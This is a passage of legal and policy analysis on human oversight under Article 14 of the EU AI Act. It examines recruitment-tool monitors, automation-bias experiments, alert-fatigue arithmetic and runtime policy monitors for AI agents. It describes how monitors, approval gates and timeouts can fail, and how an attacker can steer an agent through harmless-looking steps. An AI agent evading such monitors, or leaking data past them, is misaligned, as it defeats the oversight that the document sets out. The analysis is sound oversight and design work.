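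AESIA's examples follow the recommendation. A doctor validates or adjusts each insulin dose the pump proposes, and an official examines each application for public aid. Whatever the level, the system needs a way to be switched off immediately, and its logs should contain both what the system proposed and what the person finally did.

Baum, a computer scientist, and Laux, a legal scholar, draw the line differently in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). They ask what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process would then produce no effective decision, the person is in the loop, as when a rejection waits for the recruiter's approval. If the system would decide anyway, but the person could prevent, change or override the decision, the person is on the loop, as when a rejection goes out after an hour unless the recruiter objects. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and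 the second to a switch.

On this account, Article 14 calls for a person on the loop who is systematically prepared for the role. That person must be able to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. A recruiter who approves every ranking without thinking is in the loop but provides no oversight, while one who reads only some of the rankings may provide a good deal if they understand the tool and can stop it. The same person can be both in the loop and on it, although someone who takes part in the decisions may lack the distance to judge them critically. Baum and Laux offer this as a general account of human involvement, not as an interpretation of the Act's own terms.

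They also contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a person in the decision chain. An employer may have to satisfy both laws. A recruiter who routinely clicks through decisions would not provide effective oversight under Article 14, and monitoring the system without taking part in its decisions may not be enough for Article 22.

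Part of the disagreement with AESIA is over the meaning of "on the loop". AESIA uses it for review after the event, while Baum and Laux use it for any power to correct a system that would otherwise carry on, including the power to stop a decision before it takes effect. The rejection that goes out after an hour unless the recruiter objects fits neither of AESIA's two categories, because it doesn't need the recruiter's approval but the recruiter can still stop it. AESIA's concern that harm may be hard to undo has less force here, provided an hour is long enough for the recruiter to notice the problem.

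Bauer (2026) states the looser view most bluntly in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, saying that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system but who need not be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, cites the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification. According to Bauer, the guidelines say that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

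Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), even a person with full power to overturn a system's output would not change the system's classification, except as evidence for one of the exemptions. The draft does not specify how closely the overseer must be involved.

The European Commission describes these guidelines as non-binding and limited to classification, so they could not settle the question either. The latest published version dates from 19 May 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final one by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor.

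One passage of the draft is still useful by analogy. The Act exempts some systems that compare a finished human assessment with earlier decisions, as long as they do not replace or influence that assessment "without proper human review". The Commission says this review must be meaningful, comprehensive and take account of what the original assessor considered. The system should "not only flag, but also provide information on the discrepancies". A monitor that shows a recruiter a red light without an explanation would not meet that expectation.

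Wojdyło's article in In Principle takes a middle position, in which the oversight required depends on whether the system's effects can be undone. Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system "or" to disregard, override or reverse its output. Wojdyło argues that these must be alternatives, because if the second were a separate requirement, the Act would in practice ban every high-risk system with irreversible outputs, which Wojdyło considers implausible. If the overseer can reverse an output, it may be enough to review selected cases later, such as those that affected people challenge, ideally with periodic tests of others. If the output is irreversible, the overseer can only decide against using the system, and so has to review each case before the effect occurs. In Wojdyło's example, a system watches several thousand students during an exam and removes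 those it suspects of cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so the overseer must know of each removal beforehand and have time to examine it.

This seems the best reading of the text. Article 14(1) requires that people "can" oversee the system, and Article 14(4) lists abilities rather than actions that the overseer must perform in every case. The two-person rule for biometric identification also supports this reading, though less clearly than it may appear, because legislators could have been adding a second person to a general requirement of one. But the ability to override is useless once the harm is done. An employer can reinstate a wrongly rejected applicant while the vacancy is open but would struggle to do so after someone else has started the job, so a recruiter who reviews the tool's rejections afterwards would have to do so before the vacancy closes.

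AESIA, Baum and Laux, Bauer and Wojdyło all take the overseer to be a person. For a company choosing a monitor, the dispute is therefore about when a person must act and in how many cases.

### Four arrangements

Suppose the ranking tool's provider builds in a monitor that blocks suspicious applications without telling the recruiter. Recruiters cannot interpret, question or reverse a block they never see. At the middle setting from the earlier example, the monitor would wrongly remove 495 sound rankings out of 10,000, and no one at the employer would know. As the only oversight measure, it fails Article 14. Its blocks also need oversight, since each one affects an applicant.

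The provider could answer that people had a say because they wrote the blocking rules. Baum and Laux recognise an "anticipatory" form of control, in which someone sets limits before the system operates, but they require that this person can inspect the results and revise the limits. Otherwise, setting the limits is ordinary design. An overseer must also monitor the system consciously. A blocker could therefore form part of an oversight arrangement if it logged every block instead of acting silently, and if a trained person regularly reviewed the log and could restore applications and change the rules. Without those additions, it may still be a useful operational constraint and may help the provider meet its obligations under Articles 9 and 15.

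**An alerting monitor with a trained in-house overseer.** The monitor holds unusual rankings and passes them to a recruiter who knows the tool's limits and has the power to change a ranking or stop the tool. This arrangement can satisfy Article 14 if the provider identified the monitor as an oversight measure before sale. Compliance depends on the recruiter's ability to oversee the tool, which the monitor only partly provides. The recruiter also needs an explanation of each alert, access to unflagged rankings, and a stop control that works without an alert.

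The number of cases can still make this oversight ineffective. At the middle setting, the recruiter would receive 575 alerts, of which 80 are correct. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 48 hours. If the employer allows one afternoon, the recruiter can't check most of them, and the oversight is only nominal. Faults are even harder to find among the 9,425 unflagged rankings, of which only 20 are faulty. A random sample of 200 would contain none of them about two times in three. Sampling can show that the monitor misses a large share of cases, but for rare faults the recruiter has to rely on other signals, such as complaints and statistical comparisons between groups. The wording of the Act can't settle whether people in this position notice errors in practice, so that has to be tested by experiment.

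When a language-model judge approves decisions alone, the tool acts on its verdict without waiting for a person. A deployer cannot assign human oversight to the judge because it is not a natural person, even though the vendor may call this independent review and the judge may well be more consistent than a recruiter.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the judge is a gate, and therefore part of the decision process that a person has to oversee. The European Commission takes a similar view in its draft guidelines, although only for classification, where it would treat several AI systems that jointly influence an individual decision as one system. Adding the judge thus gives the overseer a second model to understand. A recruiter who approves whatever the judge has approved does not supply the missing human oversight. The arrangement could comply if the judge escalated doubtful cases to a recruiter who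 could also reopen the approved ones, but the judge would then be an alerting monitor and the recruiter the overseer. Even that would not be enough for remote biometric identification, where two people have to confirm every match.

**Reviewers employed by the vendor.** Some buyers may want the vendor to supply reviewers as well as software. These reviewers are natural persons, so the objection that rules out the judge doesn't apply to them. Article 14 does not say who must employ the overseer. Article 26(2), as quoted in Wojdyło's article, requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention employment either. According to Mishcon de Reya's text of Recital 73, the two people who verify a biometric match may come "from one or more entities". That passage concerns only biometric identification, but it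 would be odd for the Act to accept outsiders for its strictest form of oversight and exclude them from the ordinary one.

Competence is harder to show, because Article 14(4)(a) requires an understanding of the high-risk system itself, and the reviewers may know the monitor well but hardly know the ranking tool. They would need training on the provider's instructions, and enough knowledge of the vacancy and of discrimination law to recognise an unfair ranking. They would also need the job description and the other candidates' scores to interpret a ranking correctly.

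The main obstacle is likely to be authority, since an employer may be reluctant to let another company's staff overrule its recruitment decisions or shut down its tool in the middle of a hiring round. But a reviewer who can only mark alerts as "confirmed" or "dismissed" has no power to override under (d) or to stop the system under (e). That reviewer is in effect part of the monitor, and the employer still needs its own overseer. The contract would have to give the outside reviewers both powers and require them to respond quickly enough for an override or stop to be effective.

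The reviewers would also have a conflict of interest, because they would sometimes have to report that their own company's product had failed. The Act does not forbid this. Baum and Laux advise adding a separate layer of review when overseers lack distance. Here, the vendor's desk could handle individual alerts while someone at the employer examines the overall pattern of rankings, including those the desk has cleared.

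## Whether monitors make human oversight effective

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but sets no test for this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, even a monitor that detects problems well is useful for oversight only if a recruiter working with it stops more faulty rankings than they would without it.

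A monitor does have one clear advantage, which is that it gives a recruiter a much shorter list of cases to judge. Without it, the recruiter would scroll through thousands of sound rankings, and people are poor at long periods of passive watching, as Gaube and colleagues note. But people work differently once they have such an aid, and experiments show that some of the changes make them miss things.

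### When the monitor stays silent

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from a machine. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

A recruiter who has both a ranking tool and a monitor can rely too much on either. The recruiter may trust the tool's score and then take the absence of an alert from the monitor as confirmation that the score is sound. Without the monitor, the same recruiter might have checked a strange ranking more closely.

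In research for NASA, Skitka measured how much this silence can matter. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, following a target while they watched gauges and a map. One group had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, and the other group had none. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka had told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Over all 100 events, though, the aided group did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7.

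A vendor could fairly cite the second result, since the aid improved overall performance. But the six unannounced events were the kind of remaining risk that Article 14(2) especially targets, and the aided students missed 41% of them, compared with 3% for the unaided students. Similarly, a monitor could reduce the total number of faulty rankings while making the recruiter worse at finding those the monitor misses.

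Distrust of the aid did not prevent these errors. The students thought it announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, saw a similar effect among specialists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. Some were biased by the software even though they said they mistrusted it.

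Alberdi and colleagues argue that "complacency" is too simple an explanation. Dismissing false prompts may take so long that a reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly. A reader may also start to demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on an unmarked area, waiting for a prompt and, when none appears, letting go a borderline patient they would have recalled for more tests without the software. The software reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, which an average can hide.

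Training helps people avoid only one of the two types of error. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's messages against the instruments, others learned that they must, and a third group also learned about automation bias and both types of error. Learning about the bias cut errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with the ordinary training. None of the training reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Working in pairs didn't reduce either type of error. Skitka reports that the bias also persisted in a parallel study with pilots.

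This result suggests that an employer can't solve the problem of silence by sending recruiters on a course or seating two of them at the same screen. It doesn't show that the two-person rule in Article 14(5) is useless, because that rule requires two people to verify a biometric match separately, and these pairs worked side by side.

A better monitor may make the problem worse, because people are more likely to become complacent when a system is highly reliable, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. This also happens to trained professionals. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

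### Professionals who oversee biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, another third received advice from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest received advice from a "fair" system that ignored both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The applicants were real people who had already done a timed arithmetic task or played a lending game, and the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

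Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair system removed that preference but not the bias over nationality. The generic system turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. Professionals followed both systems equally often, although the researchers had warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals often overrode the system's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice. The professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. People can overrule a system often and still be influenced by its bias, so an employer that counts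 how often its recruiters overrule the tool would learn little about whether they correct that bias.

Other experiments differ on how far people defer to AI advice. In a University of Washington study reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice, and their choices mirrored the bias. More encouragingly, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers' odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI system as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI system as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because it flagged too many healthy patients.

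A monitor could have helped the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment by looking for bias across many decisions, since such bias does not show in single cases. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular checks of AI-assisted decisions for bias, which a statistical fairness monitor could carry out. It would have to check the recruiters' final choices as well as the tool's rankings, because recruiters add their own biases. A monitor could not address every cause of the bias. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

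The experiment bears on Article 14(4)(b), which requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat it as a duty to include a warning notice, and argue that the word "effectively" calls for measures that make the bias less likely. The evidence supports this argument, since a plain warning did not protect the professionals in Italy and Germany.

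The deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and time pressure, but Article 14 addresses the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that Article 26(2), which requires competent and supported overseers, extends the duty to deployers as far as they control those causes. They also warn that a provider might design its system so that overseers reject too many outputs, which would harm the deployer and applicants whom the tool had ranked correctly.

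### Alerts and explanations that helped

The best evidence that assistance can improve human checking comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. A second AI model checked the same 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. The AI checker was less accurate when it was less confident, and people did better than it on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Using people's judgments for those sentences and the AI checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

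The researchers then varied what people saw from the AI checker on the uncertain sentences. Showing search results and quotations from web pages, without a verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the checker's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong, so there was no overall gain. When several people saw only the evidence and voted on each sentence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

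*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not significantly improve it where the model was wrong.

For the ranking tool, this suggests that an alert should lead with the facts. The monitor could show that the applicant has the required licence and that two applicants with similar experience ranked far higher, and leave out "probably unfair, 65%". But an alert can never be quite neutral, because the recruiter can infer from its arrival that the monitor has detected a possible problem. Jain and colleagues point to earlier work in which people relied less on a machine when they had to make an initial decision before seeing its advice. An employer could ask the recruiter to make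 an initial judgement on the application before showing them the monitor's finding.

The best kind of help may also change as people gain practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, now more practiced, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across the whole set. Showing people the evidence no longer improved their results on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their results worse. A provider that tests its alerts on new recruiters can't assume that the results will hold for experienced ones.

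Practice also matters because people lose skills they no longer use. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a warning from the European Parliament that people who rely on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". A monitor could contribute to this, because a recruiter who reads only flagged applications seldom sees an ordinary one and may lose the sense of what a sound ranking looks like. Feedback would help recruiters keep learning, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got little of it. An employer could rotate recruiters between flagged cases and ordinary applications that they rank without the tool.

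### What 585 alerts a day require

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. Designers of safety systems usually set thresholds low to miss as little as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. People then lose trust in the system, an effect that *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes as "cry wolf".

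Findings on the strength of the effect are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers ignored warnings whether these were mostly right or often wrong. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers' responses changed little with the false-alarm rate.

A calculation shows what an overseer might face. Suppose that a large job platform uses the ranking tool for 10,000 decisions a day, and that 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. Its monitor is better than the one in the earlier example, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

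- The monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful decisions and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes 585 alerts.
- Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15%, are real.
- At three minutes per alert, review takes about 29 hours a day, the work of roughly four full-time people.
- Ten harmful decisions raise no alert, so nobody reviews them.
- If the overseers wrongly dismiss 30% of the real alerts, they stop 63 harms out of 100.

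Of the 37 harms that get through, 27 have been in front of a person who let them pass. The share of harms stopped is the detection rate multiplied by the share of real alerts that overseers accept:

0.90 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.63

A vendor can improve only the first factor, the detection rate. Raising it from 90% to 95% would stop three or four more harms a day. Cutting wrong dismissals from 30% to 20% would stop nine more, but this reduction depends on time, training and the design of the alerts. Overseers can also accept false alarms. If they accepted 10% of the 495 false alarms each day, they would change about 50 sound decisions, nearly as many as the harms they stop.

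**Staffing.** Four people would provide no cover for breaks, holidays or illness. Each would judge about 146 alerts a day, of which 22 or 23 are real, and would have little time for anything else. An AI system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day and three minutes per review, that difference would be 48 hours of work a day.

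The next table compares three threshold settings for the platform's monitor, again with invented rates. The last column gives the share of real alerts that overseers could wrongly dismiss and still stop 63 harms.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Review time | Wrong dismissals that still leave 63 harms stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 2,079 | 5% | 104 hours | 36% |
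| Middle | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 29 hours | 30% |
| High | 80% | 1% | 179 | 45% | 9 hours | 21% |

The low threshold looks safest, but it needs about 14 people. If the platform kept its four, they would have 51 seconds per alert, and if wrong dismissals rose from 30% to above 36%, the platform would stop fewer harms than at the middle setting. With the high threshold, the same four people would have nearly ten minutes per alert, and nearly half the alerts would be real. If that brought wrong dismissals below 21%, the platform would stop more harms than at the middle setting, even though the monitor would detect fewer. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how the overseers perform at each setting, which the vendor's detection figures don't measure.

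**Random checks.** The monitor leaves 9,415 decisions unflagged, and 10 of them are harmful. An overseer would have to read about 940 unflagged decisions to find a harmful one, which takes 47 hours, so random checks prevent very little harm directly. But they can help show whether the monitor's detection rate has dropped. Checking 100 unflagged decisions a day takes five hours. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain about two harmful decisions if the monitor still detects 90% of them, but about 11 if its detection rate has dropped to 50%. Overseers won't recognise every harmful decision in the sample, so the platform should treat the number they find as a minimum.

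The platform could put the sampled decisions into the same queue as the alerts and hide the monitor's finding until the overseer has made a first judgement. The overseer then could not assume that every case in the queue is suspect or that every case outside it is sound. Because the sampled decisions are real, AESIA's objection to deliberate errors in live use does not apply.

### How to test effectiveness

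*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether oversight meets Article 14. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but ineffective oversight can pass. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while testers count how many faulty outputs they notice and correctly override. This measures effectiveness directly, but it requires expertise in studies with human participants, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest that an experiment could follow when a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that,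 without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

Existing methods for assessing human oversight lean towards checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into two kinds of verification activity: controls, such as documents and procedures, and tests of how a system behaves. Five of the seven activities for robustness and safety are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over the system and that logs record its actions. The paper does not present the list as exhaustive, but a provider that followed it would have no data on whether its overseers catch anything.

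*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers more probing questions for employers and providers. Examples include how overseers are alerted when they should not use the system, and whether they can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptions. Gaube and colleagues provide a template that also covers how the oversight technology itself might fail. When they applied it to a hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. An employer that shares oversight with a vendor's review desk could have the same problem. Such exercises can expose flaws in an oversight design before anyone uses it, but they can't show that the design works.

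Asking overseers is not a reliable way to tell whether their oversight is effective. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, and many were highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

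An experiment can be small. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI results and three times with simulated ones. The researchers made 12 of the simulated results wrong, with eight false alarms and four misses.

The provider of the ranking tool could copy this design. It could give six recruiters a set of applications with planted faults, some flagged by the monitor and some not, and have them review the set with and without the monitor. The kind of loss that Skitka found would only show up in comparison with the session without the monitor. The provider should report results for flagged and unflagged faults separately, since a combined figure would have hidden that loss. With 12 planted faults and six recruiters, a measured miss rate of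 30% would have a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure but not to compare two similar monitors.

Published research can't replace such a test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Much of the evidence on silent monitors comes from students in a flight simulation, whose knowledge and incentives were very different from a recruiter's.

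Planted faults also have to be clear, and it is often unclear whether a result is unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the men's rate as a sign of unfairness. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which triggers the alarm. The employer may still consider the choice fair, and EU non-discrimination law depends more on context than on any fixed ratio. A test can show whether recruiters notice that a required licence went uncounted, but not whether they were right to accept a 75% ratio.

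### What a log can prove

An authority or court that examines oversight after something has gone wrong will probably rely on records. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake alone. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at the training material and time stamps. If a recruiter on the job platform cleared a day's 146 alerts in one hour, at 25 seconds each, an expert could reasonably doubt that the recruiter had read them.

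Monitors automatically record events, and vendors may offer these records as proof of human oversight. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can serve as evidence of compliance with Article 14 but does not itself fulfil the duty. To support a legal finding about a particular event, a record must classify the event in legally relevant terms and include the relation on which the finding depends, such as who had authority at the time.

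A log of alerts and decisions does not by itself show whether a person was able to intervene. For example, it might record that the monitor raised an alert at 14:03 and that the tool sent a rejection at 14:04, but not whether a recruiter was on duty, had permission to change the ranking or could have opened the application within a minute. The log would also have to include the recruiter's authority at that moment and the time available before the rejection went out. Protecting the log against tampering would not add this information.

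Janssen does not claim that the Act requires a particular format, and accepts that even a complete record may be false or may document incompetent oversight. Janssen plans an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from a plain log, a log that also shows how events are connected, and one that adds legal categories as well. The argument also leaves out fairness and robustness, which concern patterns over many decisions. To assess these, the job platform would need statistics on outcomes, including its overseers' dismissals and the results of its random checks.

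## AI agents and systems too fast for a person to check each action

A recruiter who has a few minutes for each alert can still stop a bad ranking. Some AI systems take thousands of small steps or act within milliseconds, so a person has no time to check each action. Monitor vendors have their strongest argument for these systems, because a person who had to approve every action would either slow the system down or approve everything without reading it.

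### What an agent is, and when it is high-risk

The AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for AI systems that plan their own work, call external tools and carry out chains of actions with reduced human involvement. A tool call is a request to other software, for instance to search a database or send an email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the language model in an agent chooses during the task which actions to take, in what order and how many. The same agent may therefore take different steps when it repeats a task.

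Suppose the provider of the ranking tool turns it into an agent that reads applications, looks up missing details, ranks the applicants, books interviews and emails rejections.

Nannini and colleagues classify an agent as high-risk based on the field it works in, the actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect, not simply because it is an agent. A recruitment agent that screens and ranks applicants is high-risk under Annex III. An agent that processes invoices usually is not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

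General-purpose agents are harder to classify because much depends on the purpose the provider intends. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not exempt the system if the same material indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

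### The case for letting a monitor decide

Suppose the recruitment agent handles 500 applications a day and takes 40 steps on each, or 20,000 steps a day. At 30 seconds per step, approving them would take about 167 hours, the daily work of more than 20 people. Most steps would be trivial, such as opening a file, and the reviewers would soon approve them without checking. Many agents ask their own user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that this blurs the distinction between user and overseer.

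Kaptein and colleagues also object to relying on approval because an earlier step may already have broken a rule by the time the reviewer sees a request. An attacker can also lead an agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. In their view, sending every action to a person would comply with the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose.

The case for runtime monitors is stronger when a system acts too fast for a person to check each action. A safety component in an electricity grid, for example, might have to disconnect a faulty line within 50 milliseconds. Nobody can read a screen and press a button in that time, but a simple rule can run. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) estimates that checks on structured data take between a few microseconds and a few milliseconds, while a strong language model may need tens of seconds. A monitor for the grid component would therefore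 have to apply fixed rules, because a second model could not judge the action in time.

If Article 14 required a person to approve each action, no component that acts too fast for a person to check could comply. But the Act classifies critical infrastructure as a high-risk use rather than a prohibited one, so legislators presumably expected some other form of oversight. Baum and Laux describe one such form, in which the overseer need not take part in every decision.

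The argument is weaker for the recruitment agent than for the grid. Nobody can sensibly approve 20,000 steps, but those steps lead to only 500 outcomes, each an invitation or a rejection. Spending five minutes reviewing each outcome would take about 42 hours of work a day, or just over five people. This is possible but expensive, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that the cost of oversight can undermine the point of using an autonomous agent. Still, the number of steps does not justify sending rejections that no person has reviewed.

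### Rules before, review afterwards

The "anticipatory" control that Baum and Laux recognise, in which a person sets limits before the system operates, has since become a fuller proposal. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a cycle that would work like this for the recruitment agent:

1. Before the agent starts, a responsible person writes down its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values that should guide it where the rules run out, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person.
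2. While the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed action with the rules.
3. When a case meets one of the hand-over conditions, the monitor escalates it.
4. Afterwards, people inspect what the agent did, look for patterns across many cases and revise the rules.

One example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because their requests come at short notice. The head of the group can see this pattern only by looking at the whole week, and can then add a rule that protects time for students.

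Baum and colleagues want advance rules to complement live intervention, not replace it. They argue that the cycle is compatible with the five abilities in Article 14(4) because readable records help people monitor the agent, and hand-overs and revisable rules help people override and stop it.

Kaptein and colleagues work out the monitor's part of the cycle mathematically. They call the sequence of steps that an agent has taken its path, and define a policy as a function:

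π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity, P is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, for example to decide whether this agent may send email. A policy on paths can also depend on whether the agent read confidential data ten steps earlier.

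The monitor then combines the results of all n policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Suppose the recruitment agent has read an applicant's medical note, which the employer rates 3 out of 4 for sensitivity, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The policy against data leaks returns 3/4, or 0.75. If a second policy returns 0.2 and the rest return 0, the score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. Depending on the employer's thresholds, the monitor lets the email pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent, which can mean pausing until a person approves.

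The combined score equals the chance of a violation only if the individual results are accurate and independent of each other. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current systems use the numbers as severity ratings, which nobody has yet calibrated against real violations. They also warn that many low results can produce a high score. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a product.

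### A purchase order with a ten-minute limit

Besanson translates Article 14 into a rule for an agent that buys supplies for a company. Any purchase order of €50,000 or more goes to a procurement manager, who has 600 seconds to decide. If nobody answers, the system denies the order. Annex III does not list buying supplies, so Article 14 would not normally apply to this agent, but the same mechanism could hold back a recruitment agent's rejections.

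Suppose the agent proposes an order for €72,000.

1. A gate checks the name of the tool and the amount before the order leaves the system. Both match the rule, so the gate suspends the order. It does this without a language model.
2. A router sends the order to the procurement managers and starts the clock.
3. A manager approves, refuses or changes the order. If the manager approves, the order goes to the purchasing software, which separately blocks suppliers that have not passed identity and sanctions checks. If the manager refuses, the agent plans again. If the manager changes the order, it goes back through the gate, in case the new version breaks another rule.
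4. If 600 seconds pass without a decision, the system denies the order and ends the agent's run.
5. The log records the order, the rule that applied, the manager's decision and the outcome.

Under this rule, a manager must approve every large order before it goes out. If the managers are away, the agent has to wait, which delays the order.

If the timeout is instead set to allow the order, it goes out after ten minutes whether or not the manager has read it. Besanson considers this the opposite of what Article 14 requires, because the safeguard stops working just when the reviewers are overloaded.

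It would also fail on quiet days. In Besanson's simulation, two reviewers need six minutes per case on average and are busy 42% of the time. Standard queueing formulas then give an average wait of only 77 seconds before review starts. But because the model assumes that review times vary widely, about 26% of cases would take longer than the 600-second timeout from arrival to decision. If the system denies orders that time out, the company loses about a quarter of its large orders or has to submit them again. If the system allows them, about a quarter go out before anyone has decided.

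Article 14 does not mention timeouts, so allowing an order by default is not automatically a breach. This resembles the rejection that goes out after an hour unless the recruiter objects. It can leave the manager in control if someone is on duty, has time to understand the order and can still cancel it afterwards. Without those conditions, the manager has no real power to override the agent. A company that allows orders by default would have to show that the conditions held each time an order went through on a timeout, whereas one that denies them by default would only have to show that the gate worked.

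However, whether denial is the safer default depends on the action. If the recruitment agent proposes to reject an applicant and no recruiter answers, denying the action keeps that person under consideration. But when the agent proposes an interview, the same default makes the applicant lose a chance without any human decision. Whoever writes the rules has to decide, for each kind of action, which outcome does least harm when nobody responds.

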